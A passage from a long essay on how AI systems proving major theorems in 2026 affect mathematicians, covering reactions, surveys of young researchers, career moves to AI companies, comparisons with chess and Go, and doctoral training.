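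His other argument is that mathematicians understand best what they have written themselves, so reading cannot replace writing. This is a good reason for Tao to write his own explanation even if an AI could write a better one. Mathematicians will still have to understand theorems for themselves, even when a machine explains them. They will therefore always have something to do, though they may not be paid for it.

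### A library with no readers

In his blog post *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, quoted by Understanding AI, Daniel Litt imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem and has excellent guides who can find and explain the answer to any question. He thinks a mathematician who entered would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work". They would ask about the Riemann hypothesis and their own favourite problems, and keep going until they understood the answers.

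Mathematicians' reaction to the Riemann proof supports Litt. Hundreds attended Jack Thorne's talk within two weeks, and Michael Rubinstein began his guide within two days. But these people already had the training to follow the argument. Litt's thought experiment explains why mathematicians would enjoy the library, but not where the next generation of readers would come from. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Litt himself said, at a meeting in OpenAI's offices in August, that there was a chance that "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost".

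Timothy Gowers similarly worries that the literature could grow enormously without a community of experts who understand it. Almost all of mathematics would then be like the old papers that nobody reads any more. This has already happened on a small scale. In 1994, Thurston thought that few people still understood foliations as experts had in his youth.

Frank Calegari gives the classification of the finite simple groups as another example. It was a great success, but once the famous problem was solved, interest in the subject fell and mathematicians mostly turned to other areas. Good questions remained, and John Conway's favourite was why the Monster, an exceptionally large finite simple group, exists. Calegari wants others to follow Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who worked on a revised proof of the classification, and he wants departments to value such work when they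 hire.

Calegari was responding partly to Hugo Duminil-Copin, who found that the October release claimed to solve every major open problem he had mentioned in public. Calegari's comparison with the periodic table is meant to reassure people in this position, since the table gave chemists better questions and so more to do. He regards a field's central problems as the limits of current understanding, so solving one opens new areas to study. But chemists did not have to share those new areas with a machine that could explore them faster.

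### Concepts made for human minds

Akshay Venkatesh thinks AI may change the concepts of mathematics as well as its proofs. He compares his solution of a contest problem with one by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing once n is large enough. The only answer is a = b = 1. Venkatesh began by considering remainders on division by a prime number, since division and other familiar operations still work on these remainders. This led him to the primes that divide ab + 1. AlphaProof went straight to remainders on division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime.

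If a is 2 and b is 3, for example, then ab + 1 is 7, and the two numbers are 2ⁿ + 3 and 3ⁿ + 2. When n is 5, they are 35 and 245, and 7 divides both. When n is 6, they are 67 and 731, and 7 divides neither. This pattern repeats every six steps, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant. Venkatesh and AlphaProof used closely related arguments, but his began with a concept that suits human memory and habits.

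Venkatesh argues that concepts and machines compete because both save people from thinking through every detail. For one of his papers, he and a co-author built an elaborate theory to determine whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but says they would not have bothered if a machine could have given them the answer. So AI could slow the invention of concepts even if it never invents any itself.

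Venkatesh adopts a definition by Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh, who called mathematics the study of "mental objects with reproducible properties". On this definition, a theorem becomes part of mathematics only when people can hold it in their minds and pass it on. That gives people a permanent place in the subject, but only by definition. Venkatesh also warns that society may not keep paying for the long training that advanced concepts require, and urges mathematicians to communicate better with people outside their field.

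Others think inventing concepts will remain the hardest part of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem of his own that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it. It was straightforward to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express.

In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) gives a reason why AI might struggle to develop important new concepts. Companies train models to find proofs by rewarding successful attempts. Bernhard Riemann introduced the general idea of a manifold in a lecture in the 1850s, but its value became clear only over decades, notably when Einstein used Riemann's geometry in general relativity. Avigad argues that no training method could have rewarded Riemann's choices in time. Klainerman similarly asks what a machine would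 have to optimise to discover calculus or quantum mechanics.

This argument is weaker than it seems. Riemann died before the lecture was published, so a mind can evidently produce such ideas without that kind of feedback. A model could also learn from the historical record which definitions turned out to be useful, though nobody knows whether that would be enough.

Avigad also wrote that AI had so far solved problems by combining available techniques. His essay appeared on 5 October, the day before OpenAI's release. Roman Sauer has since called two of the October solutions deeply creative, and Claude's proposal about theta lifts surprised Alpöge. Mathematicians will need time to judge how much in these proofs is new, but Avigad's description is now harder to defend.

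### Tsimerman's forecast and the replies

According to Klainerman, Jacob Tsimerman ended his July congress lecture by predicting that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would produce conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. If he is right, mathematicians cannot count on explanation or theory building remaining human work. He thinks AI has already done several things once considered beyond it.

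There is some evidence for this beyond famous theorems. In summer 2026 Ronnie Cheng finished a paper on matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independence. Before releasing it, he gave the problem to an AI system called Danus, which had no access to his work. According to Weinreich, Danus wrote a paper with an equivalent proof. Weinreich considers this more threatening than a counterexample, because most research consists of papers like Cheng's. But this was one experiment, and Cheng had chosen a problem he already knew was worth solving and could be solved.

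Klainerman calls Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible, partly because they discourage young people. That is a reason to state the predictions carefully, but they could still be correct. Klainerman's better argument is that success at finding proofs does not show that AI can invent theories. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks the evidence is consistent both with models producing new theories and with their hitting a limit before then.

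Yu Deng's reply to such forecasts is that mathematicians will keep redefining what counts as technical. Jordan Ellenberg made a similar argument in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*. Calculations that once counted as research became routine when computers could do them, and mathematicians moved on. If machines took over today's research, he wrote, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation.'"

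This account accurately describes what happened with calculators and algebra software, which left people the harder task of deciding what to calculate. It holds only as long as mathematicians can do something that machines cannot, and Tsimerman denies that they will be able to. Ellenberg made an exception for machines that completely surpass human minds. He compared mathematicians to action heroes running just ahead of a fireball, and machines' progress has sped up a great deal since 2014. Politicians can also reclassify research. Two people pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study.

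Shing-Tung Yau compares AI with a telescope, which leads to a conclusion similar to Deng's, because someone has to decide where to point it. But in Jarred Sumner's run on the zeta function, Claude proposed what to examine next, and a tool that does this leaves its user with less to decide.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

A machine has already completed the main goal of one mathematician's project. The British research council EPSRC gave Kevin Buzzard £1 million over five years to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had done this in 11 days. The model formalised the whole proof, while Buzzard had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s.

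In a post on Xena, Buzzard listed what he had promised the research council and what remained:

| Promise | After Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|
| Reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results from the 1980s | Anthropic's model did this and more |
| Add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib | Work continues |
| Write an interactive document that lets people explore the modern proof | Work continues |

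The results of the two remaining tasks are meant for other people to use. Anthropic's code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as all of Mathlib, and it follows the 1990s argument rather than the modern one that Buzzard is formalising. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers behind it. Some intermediate results covered only the special curves that the proof needed, and others used different definitions from the papers. Asher found no errors, but later researchers need general results with standard definitions, which Mathlib is meant to provide.

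Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure the proof was correct, but he was excited that machines could formalise thousands of pages of research. He expects them to find gaps in the Langlands programme, where papers sometimes rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down.

His list is the most concrete answer to what is left, but it may not last. Buzzard guessed that Anthropic would not write the document for human readers because it would consider its job done. That guess concerns the company's priorities rather than its models' abilities. In November, Anthropic's staff took only five days to produce a far shorter version of the Riemann proof and a more readable one. Even if a company built the library and wrote the guide, people would still have to learn the proof themselves and choose which definitions to adopt.

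### How earlier forecasts turned out

Since several answers depend on what AI will do next, it is worth checking how well people have predicted this so far.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thurston, 1994: "in not too many years", programs that help people write formally correct mathematics would be part of the usual working environment | It took about three decades |
| Tao, 2023: AI could be a reliable co-author in research by 2026 | The Decoder judged this accurate |
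| Buzzard, during his Fermat project: a tool that made short work of the formalisation might appear in five years | It appeared before the five-year project ended |
| Litt, spring 2026: sceptics were wrong about AI's potential | OpenAI announced the unit distance result in May |
| Tao, July 2026: "very, very close" to a verified major result that nobody could explain | Alpöge released the Riemann proof four months later |
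| Tsimerman, July 2026: superhuman proofs, conjectures and definitions within a few years | Rapid progress on proofs, but little evidence about definitions |

Buzzard's remark comes from a news article reposted on a forum by the user nymnympseudonym. He said only that such a tool was possible. Tao's 2023 forecast holds up well for finding proofs, but "reliable" is a little strong, since people still have to correct some AI papers and rewrite many more. Litt did not set a date. He told Nature he was puzzled that AI was not already making big discoveries, given that it knew so much mathematics and never got tired.

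The Riemann hypothesis was proved sooner than Alpöge had expected as a student. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) cited Claude's published attempt as one of several results that showed both the abilities and the limits of AI. It grouped the advances up to then into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The full proof came three months later. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by the start of 2026. People using AI solved two more between September and November.

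These forecasts are a biased sample, because people tend to repeat the ones that came true. But they suggest that since 2023 the cautious forecasts have underestimated how quickly machines would solve stated problems. Cautious forecasts are therefore a poor basis for choosing a career or a research topic. We can't yet check the gloomiest forecasts, such as the warning in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) that there will be "no more math in 50 years" unless mathematicians adapt.

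Tsimerman's claim about definitions will also be hard to test, because a definition succeeds only if other people find it useful, and for Riemann's manifolds that took decades. Lean can check a proof in a day. An AI system may already have proposed a definition that textbooks will one day adopt, and nobody would know yet.

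## What does this do to mathematicians' sense of who they are?

Many mathematicians thought of themselves as people who could solve problems that almost nobody else could. AI has made that less true, and professors with permanent jobs can feel this loss as strongly as students still looking for one.

### Skill, effort, recognition and pleasure

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls the work he is proudest of. As a graduate student, he spent a couple of years studying games in which two partners share quantum particles but may not talk. If they win one game 90 per cent of the time and play 100 games independently, they win them all about once in 38,000 tries. If they receive the questions for all 100 games at once, they may coordinate their answers and do better. In 2016 Yuen proved that their chance of winning every game must still fall towards zero as the number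 of games grows, but he could guarantee only a slow decline. He worked on the problem at night and at weekends, and learned that he "could solve hard problems that (some) people cared about".

Yuen learned from those years that he had a rare skill, and his peers could see it in the theorem. Mathematicians also enjoy the work itself. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes the pleasure of staring at a blank sheet of paper and exploring the unknown by thought alone, and argues that nobody would stay in the profession without it.

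Mathematicians gave each other recognition by rules that few people stated openly, which Bessis calls their "honor code". Under this code, new definitions earn no recognition, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Bessis thinks the code was toxic, but also useful because judging people by their theorems left less room for favouritism.

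The code also rewarded deeper work indirectly. Bessis raised his standing by solving the K(π,1) conjecture for a class of symmetry groups. The solution depended on a definition from an earlier paper that he never submitted to a journal, and he considers that definition the better mathematics. As long as people needed new concepts to settle big conjectures, a theorem was good evidence that its author had found one. Bessis calls this system the "theorem economy" in his title, because mathematicians created value with concepts but earned their living with theorems. AI undermines it by producing theorems without the concepts.

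### Solvers, theory builders and expositors

People do mathematics for different reasons, and AI affects some more than others. In *Three Cultures of Math*, Kirov describes mathematics as a sport, an economic activity and an art. In the sport, people compete to solve hard problems, and the winners get their names on theorems. Kirov thinks the sport has no future, because AI is the ultimate doping and nobody can ban it. People would still have to check the machines' solutions, but he doubts that anyone would want to play a sport that consisted only of checking.

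Outsiders can now do some of what made problem solvers special. Shanmu Jin, a Chinese medical resident, used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which had defeated professionals for decades (Thompson, *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, 2026). In July the start-up founder Dmitry Rybin asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a hypothesis about network flows and kept prodding it until it found a counterexample. He checked and announced the result while watching a film with friends, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work* (2026).

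So far, AI has taken over less of what theory builders do. One of OpenAI's ten August results, the non-sofic group, bridged a gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly wrote a paper simplifying the result and building on it. Thom told the newspaper that the new concepts had come from people engaging with the proof, and that AI was not yet producing them. But if Bessis is right, theory builders also depended on theorems for recognition, so they can lose status even while AI remains unable to do their work.

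Some of them may also be relying on abilities that are less safe than they think. In *A Letter From 2029*, a fictional letter from a mathematician looking back, the narrator had trusted that judgement and taste would stay human, but concludes that a skill may be hard to put into words without being hard for a machine to copy. The letter expresses a fear and isn't evidence, but language models did learn to write fluent prose, a skill people also find hard to explain.

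Expositors, whom Hardy despised, are now better placed than problem solvers. A good expositor understands which parts of an argument are difficult. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped to write the human version of the unit distance disproof, told The Washington Post that the best models do not quite understand this. Models may learn it too, and mathematicians will not come to admire exposition just because machines do it badly.

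Kirov expects mathematics to survive as an art because he regards the experience of mathematical beauty as essentially human. He admits that optimism is easier for him as a hobbyist, since his career does not depend on mathematics. He worries more about mathematics as an economic activity, because engineers may ask AI directly for the mathematics they need, and funders may then see less reason to pay mathematicians.

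### Grief, anger, humility and excitement

Two days after OpenAI's October release, the hosts of the blog Proofs and Prompts published short reactions from mathematicians and invited more by email. They wanted a record of people's gut feelings. Contributors signed with only their names, to make clear that everyone was "in this together", so readers cannot easily compare students' reactions with professors'. People with strong feelings were also more likely to write.

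Disorientation is a common reaction. Henry Bradford felt that events had moved so far ahead of mathematicians that he did not know how to begin working out a response. The group theorist Xiaolei Wu woke up one day to many messages containing the same file, which listed solutions to almost all the major open problems in his field. He had expected this to happen, but about a year later. Some people online were still insisting that the problems solved in their fields were unimportant, but Wu felt he was already past that stage.

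Other mathematicians grieved. Nicholas Williams wrote that the ability to solve problems had helped distinguish mathematicians, and that the end of that era was sad for people who like solving them. Hugo Duminil-Copin said he cried on the night of the release and woke his daughter. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University told Thompson he was exhilarated on some days and discombobulated on others, with "enormous grief" throughout. He feels that people like him are the addressees of a letter in which Archimedes expected later discoverers to add theorems he had not found. Thompson concludes that bruised pride explains only part of the sorrow, and that mathematicians also fear the end of a conversation more than two thousand years old.

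Yuen's loss was more personal. He had always meant to return to his problem about quantum games and prove that the chance of winning every game falls exponentially as the number of games grows. He tried GPT-5.5 on it in July, with little success. On 1 August OpenAI published a proof that started where his paper had stopped. Yuen was gratified that it built on his work and in awe of the result, but disappointed that the write-up covered routine steps at length and the crucial one too briefly. He then asked what would happen when AI had solved the handful of favourite problems he had thought about for 15 years. He has plenty of other problems he likes, but he finds it hard to acquire a new favourite.

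Some mathematicians were angry both at the companies and at colleagues who had joined them. On 10 September Ken Ono, who had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, told about 150 people at the University of California, Berkeley, that students might graduate into a profession that no longer existed. "You need to brace," he said. According to Quanta Magazine, the audience was so frustrated that he could not finish a slide without more questions. Henry Wilton called the October release a great way to destroy the community of mathematicians, if that was OpenAI's aim. But Aaronson stressed that the Association for Human Mathematics, which condemned the release, speaks only for its members.

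In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Amit Sahai (2026), a computer scientist at UCLA, remembers fellow undergraduates who could follow the ideas but needed much longer than the best students, and who nearly all gave up on research. The people who stayed had seldom felt unable to keep up, or had overcome the feeling through hard work. Now, he writes, everyone will learn how it feels. Aaronson had made the same point more bluntly in September, writing that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the main provers of theorems.

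Mathematicians who are excited about AI often have reservations. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool that has helped him prove and formalise new theorems, but adds that he is speaking for himself at this stage in his career. Tim Santens found OpenAI's theorem about the zeta function almost unbelievable, and thinks mathematical research will need a massive transformation. Miek Messerschmidt, a lecturer in Johannesburg, told Coda Story that Claude had solved a problem of his within 30 minutes. He was relieved to escape a dead end but disconcerted by the speed.

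### How common are these feelings?

Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". He urged his colleagues to ask why they do mathematics, according to *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026). Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later asked this question in a survey.

Students in MIT's mathematics department had planned a small questionnaire for their own department so that they could write to its leaders about AI. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that it spread to nearly 60 institutions and that 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers answered anonymously. Most were in the United States, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026). The students published the results on 29 October, three weeks before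 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) gives the percentages on each side of several questions.

| Question | More negative answer | More positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| How has your motivation for research changed? | Less motivated: 77% | More motivated: 10% |
| Do you like using AI in your research? | Dislike it: 55% | Like it: 31% |
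| Has your chance of staying in academic mathematics changed since mid-July? | Lower: 70% | Higher: 9% |

The students warn that their respondents volunteered and do not represent all mathematicians. Discouraged people probably had more reason to answer. But the result on motivation is so lopsided that discouraged people could be a minority of those who saw the questionnaire only if they were more than three times as likely to answer it as everyone else. The survey provides no evidence about established professors, who have much less to lose.

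Respondents most often said they chose mathematics to understand a field deeply or to create or appreciate beauty. Solving problems came third. Yet 76.5 per cent of those who answered another question said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they were working on. These answers are compatible because losing a problem may also mean losing the credit and the reason to spend a year learning the subject. But they count against Kirov's hope that people who love mathematics for its beauty are safe. Many of these young mathematicians chose it for understanding or beauty, and most of them have lost motivation anyway. Fear for their careers probably explains part of the drop.

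Other surveys are smaller or less formal. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) had 31 respondents, who varied widely in how much they used AI, but most did not want it to automate mathematics fully. In *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026), Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol invited researchers to answer six or fourteen open questions, some about their own economic position. Hagen describes it as a way to help people collect their thoughts, not a rigorous survey. One commenter asked for real statistics, because the debate had left them unsure what anyone outside a vocal few believed.

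In November theHigherGeometer drew attention to an anonymous vote for people who had published an article in a mathematics journal within the past five years. Participants sign in with a researcher identity number, rate statements about AI and can add their own. These requirements exclude strangers, but also new PhDs who have submitted a first paper and not yet published one. The vote and the MIT survey therefore reach rather different people, and participants in both choose whether to take part.

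### Conductors, curators and interpreters

Mathematicians who expect their work to change have compared it to other professions. Abhishek Saha already feels like a conductor when he hands routine work to AI. At OpenAI's August meeting, Sébastien Bubeck suggested that hundreds of people might work on one problem together, as software engineers do, or pool huge resources and use AI models as physicists use particle accelerators. He also suggested that mathematicians might become like museum curators, choosing among discoveries that AI makes.

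In *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch (2026) of MIT criticise an "ownership culture" that, in their view, has judged mathematicians by priority and publication records. They want mathematicians to define themselves instead by "intellectual agency", meaning deep understanding, judgement, vision and the ability to communicate. They see plenty of work for such people, including repairing and formalising the existing literature with AI's help.

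Sahai gives the most ambitious argument for mathematicians as interpreters. Suppose an AI system designs a fusion power plant with an output of one terawatt, as much as a thousand large nuclear reactors, based on principles nobody has used before. A machine could prove a theorem about the plant's safety, but the theorem would apply only to a mathematical model of the plant. People would still have to judge whether the model fits the real plant and how good the evidence for it is. Sahai therefore wants society to support far more mathematicians, as a "deployable intellectual reserve" to call on to understand such breakthroughs.

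Sahai considers two objections. The first is that AI could answer these questions too. He replies that decisions of enormous consequence would then rest on reasons that no human community understands. The second is that AI will make each expert so productive that society needs fewer of them. He answers that understanding takes time and that there is a limit to what one person can do. His argument is strongest for power plants and other dangerous technology. It gives much less reason to pay someone to understand a theorem about foliations, and engineers may have the skills to check a reactor model as much as number theorists do.

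More than half of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey said they would leave the field if digesting AI proofs were the only research left. DeepTech reports that some respondents saw the role of interpreter as a comfortable idea for tenured professors and technology companies, and asked who would pay large numbers of young people to do it. They also expected AI to take over this work eventually. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, and said that even if every plank is sound, a person who has never climbed through the valley will not understand why the bridge has to be there.

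A mathematician's freedom to choose the work also matters. Jack Thorne chose to study the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and lectured on it to hundreds of colleagues, who could admire his grasp of it. Some junior mathematicians told the MIT students that professors kept sending them AI-generated proofs to check, and joked that they had become tools for finding AI's mistakes. Both jobs involve interpreting machine proofs, but only Thorne's brings much recognition. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, tasmin similarly complains about people who post important counterexamples on social media and leave other mathematicians to deal with the consequences.

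### Mathematicians who avoid AI

Some mathematicians, whom colleagues have started to call "AI vegans", refuse to use AI in their research, and not only because of the quality of its results. Max Weinreich told Coda Story that the AI boom poses major environmental and financial risks to society, and he had argued in an essay that mathematicians should use their intellectual authority to oppose AI's development. Ila Varma of the University of Toronto says companies use mathematics to persuade the public that AI is intelligent and should do people's thinking for them.

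Mathematicians can still do excellent work without AI. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* compares two collaborations that both made important advances. One excluded AI on ethical grounds, and the other treated it as an indispensable partner. But two successes are not enough to show what mathematicians lose by abstaining, and many who dislike AI feel unable to avoid it. In the MIT survey, more than 60 per cent of AI users paid for subscriptions themselves. About 17 per cent of all respondents spent $200 a month, often because they were afraid of falling behind.

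The share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026). In 6 per cent, the authors credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. More preprints may have involved AI, since authors may use it without mentioning it. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie checked every new submission in two fields for a week in September, partly to remind authors politely of their duty to report their methods.

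According to Hadari and Koberda, even a paper written entirely without AI has lost its "aura", a term they borrow from the critic Walter Benjamin, who used it for the authenticity and history of an original work of art. A mathematical paper had an aura because readers assumed that a person had gone through the inquiry it described. Now readers wonder whether AI helped and whether it could have done better. Hadari and Koberda imagine two identical papers, one by a person working alone and one by a machine. The theorems are worth the same, but readers can no longer take a paper as evidence of a mind at work without further information, however honest the author is.

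An agreement not to use AI can also be hard to enforce. One respondent to the MIT survey described a visitor whose hosts showed him a problem they had worked on for months. They all agreed to solve it together by traditional means. A few days later the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof.

Michael Harris told Coda Story in August that resistance to AI was growing, especially among young mathematicians, and would become evident within months. The MIT survey gives some support for this, since more respondents disliked using AI than liked it. Etingof and Gerovitch, who favour using AI, want colleagues to respect those who do not. A panel at MIT on 16 November about the future of the subject considered opportunities for both groups (Chu, 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*). Panellist Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said that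 mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years.

### Mathematicians who join the companies

By April 2026 mathematicians were leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic, Axiom Math and Math Inc., as Quanta Magazine reported. The best-known departure came in July, when Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and announced at a press conference the same day that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that he had used the publicity to direct as many people as he could towards AI safety. Given that he expects AI to surpass mathematicians within a few years, leaving at the height of his career makes sense.

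When Tsimerman received the Fields Medal, the profession's highest recognition, he said that the profession would not survive in its present form. He also joined one of the companies changing it. A mathematics professor who spoke to Coda Story off the record called this "a dick move", and the anger is understandable. Joshua Grochow of the University of Colorado Boulder said these companies tell the public that they have solved the hardest intellectual task there is and can therefore solve everything. Employing a medallist makes that message more convincing, even if he works on safety.

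Weinreich and Tsimerman agree that a mathematician's reputation brings influence outside mathematics. Weinreich wants to use it against AI companies, while Tsimerman hopes to make AI safer by working at one. Neither strategy has been shown to work better, and Tsimerman had been at OpenAI for only a few months by December.

Mathematicians who join a company do not always give up their old identity. Levent Alpöge has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics since he joined Anthropic, using knowledge he built up as a student. In this respect he is still a traditional problem solver, though with better tools than his rivals. Other mathematicians can admire this, but most cannot do the same because they lack access to unreleased models.

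### What happened to chess and Go players?

Professional chess and Go players lost their superiority over machines earlier. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history. Lee retired three years later, explaining that even the best human player now faced an opponent nobody could defeat. Mathematicians who loved solving problems grieve for similar reasons.

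Both games survived. Professionals train with programs far stronger than they are, organisers forbid those programs during play, and audiences still want to watch people compete. Kirov's point about doping makes this less encouraging for mathematics than it looks. Research has no referee who can keep machines out, and hardly anyone watches it. Chess players can also play another game after a computer wins one, but a problem that a computer has solved is no longer open to anyone else.

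Bessis wrote his essay after he heard the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compare mathematics to chess and Go, as a closed system with rules. He rejects the comparison because mathematicians keep inventing concepts and give meaning to the symbols they work with. According to DeepTech, the German Mathematical Society agreed in a statement on 13 November, saying that mathematics is not a closed system that training can exhaust, as it might a board game. Bessis and the society are right about mathematics as a whole. But once someone has stated a problem precisely, solving it is much more like a game, because Lean can check whether a machine's proof is correct. Hinton's comparison therefore fits the work that problem solvers built their identity on.

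Chess also suggests that the conductors' skill may not stay valuable. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won a tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters with computers of their own. The amateurs were good at directing the programs, as Jarred Sumner was at directing Claude. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, and directing them, which had looked like the future of the game, soon lost most of its value.

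The International Mathematical Olympiad is the part of mathematics most like chess, because its organisers set the problems, supervise the contestants and keep computers out of the room. According to Coda Story, the Chinese AI model RedNote earned a perfect score on this year's problems, and students still travelled to Shanghai in July to compete against one another.

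## What changes for students, hiring and journals?

Doctoral students need to prove results that nobody has published, and AI has made the easier ones scarce. Olympiad contestants don't have this problem, because they can train on problems that computers solved long ago. AI has also made publication lists a poor guide to who can do research, so some of the universities and conferences that relied on them are now looking for ways to judge what people understand.

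### The missing first problem

Supervisors often start students on a modest open problem. A student takes a recent paper, looks for places where its result might be improved, learns the author's techniques and tries to do slightly better. Haggstrom's *A paradigm shift in mathematics* quotes a supervisor who thinks this option disappears if language models can solve "gentle problems". According to this supervisor, beginners will now have to prove something that a model cannot, whereas before it was enough to prove something that nobody had proved.

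Solving a modest problem used to give a student practice and a first paper, and it showed the supervisor what the student could do. Students can still practise on a problem that a model would solve in an hour. But a journal has little reason to publish the result, and a supervisor cannot tell from a finished proof whether the idea came from the student or a model.

The practice students get during a doctorate may be the hardest thing to replace. NWQuantum's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, from the University of Washington, describes how they spend years on the details of technical arguments and so learn to tell when an approach is promising and when a problem is leading them in the wrong direction. People who direct AI need the same judgement. The researchers found that their AI could quickly write large amounts of complex working code, then get stuck for hours on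 printing which pass of a loop the program had reached.

A company can quickly finish work that was meant to teach people something, as happened with one student's project. In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student in Lausanne, began to formalise Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions. The project became his master's thesis, and from July 2025 the team invited volunteers to join. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) recounts that the start-up Math Inc. contributed in November, went silent, and then secretly used its agent Gauss to finish the formal proof, and that Hariharan came to Avigad's office door looking pale.

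Avigad considers the finished formalisation "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and build libraries for later work, and feared that nobody would bother to improve the code once Math Inc. announced that the project was done. The company has since agreed to share the credit and help revise the code. Hariharan already had his thesis, but a student who started a similar project today might lose the project before learning much from it.

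### What students hear from their elders

In *Navigating the AI Crisis* (2026), the mathematician Tarik Aougab reports that some supervisors now tell students to stop reading and practising mathematics in the old way. He thinks this is as misguided as it would have been to stop teaching integration when the algebra program Mathematica appeared. He advises graduate students to keep working through standard texts and exercises, alone and in groups. He also advises them to find out what AI can do in their own area, because colleagues will probably place less value on work that a model can do easily. He warns that supervisors know a lot of mathematics but know no more than their students about how to learn it alongside AI.

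The comparison with integration is limited because a calculus teacher can keep software out of a two-hour exam, while doctoral students work unsupervised for years and many fear falling behind if they avoid AI. Aougab's advice therefore depends heavily on self-restraint. Etingof and Gerovitch would also change graduate education itself, so that it relies more on talks, discussion, oral exams, mentoring and collaborative work, where students have to think in front of other people. They also propose research labs in which people think together, then use AI carefully and check what it produces.

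Aougab also urges students to practise explaining mathematics by running seminars where nobody fears judgement and by writing up lecture notes for others. He blames the profession for some of the appeal of chatbots, because many young mathematicians find MathOverflow, a website for research-level questions, so intimidating that they would rather ask ChatGPT. He also wants students to compare their pay and workloads and to organise with students in other departments.

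Aougab does not tell students whether to use AI, but Kevin Buzzard is blunter. In a post that Michael Harris quotes in Silicon Reckoner, Buzzard recalls a colleague at Imperial College London who thought students were crazy to pay $200 a month for AI models. Buzzard replied that any doctoral student who was not paying was crazy. The subscription would cost $9,600 over a four-year doctorate. He learned that Harvard already gives its doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty free access to Claude Fable. If Buzzard is right about how useful the models are, departments that leave students to pay put them at a disadvantage.

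Calegari recommends broad training. He is distressed by how many mathematicians, at every level, cannot explain to someone slightly outside their field why their work is interesting. He knew at 17 that he wanted to work in number theory, but he studied in Melbourne among former students of William Thurston and absorbed a lot of geometry, which he says has helped his career immeasurably. He hopes AI will free people from spending their careers on the first natural conjecture they cannot prove. Since he was 15, he has been fascinated by the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + ..., in which each term is one divided by a cube. Roger Apéry proved in the 1970s that the sum cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers, but Calegari cares less about that result than what the proof suggests about other areas of mathematics.

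There are now hundreds of proofs that nobody understands well, and a supervisor could start a student on one of them. The student would learn techniques by working out why they succeed, but would learn less about coping with a problem that may have no solution, which is much of what research involves.

Students cannot reorganise a doctoral programme themselves. *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room* (Canonne, 2026) addresses senior academics. It quotes the computer scientist Omer Reingold, who says it is a privilege to contemplate the end of one's profession from a tenured job. Reingold argues that senior people owe their junior colleagues "active leadership rather than abandonment".

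### Why a list of papers no longer shows ability

Universities have long judged mathematicians by their papers. Baker points out that the ability to develop powerful theories used to go together with the ability to think like a mathematician and train the next generation, so people used the first as a stand-in for the others. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, claims that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks. He is a software expert offering an observation, not a measured result. But the claim is plausible for at least some kinds of thesis, because Liam Price solved several Erdős problems without a mathematics degree.

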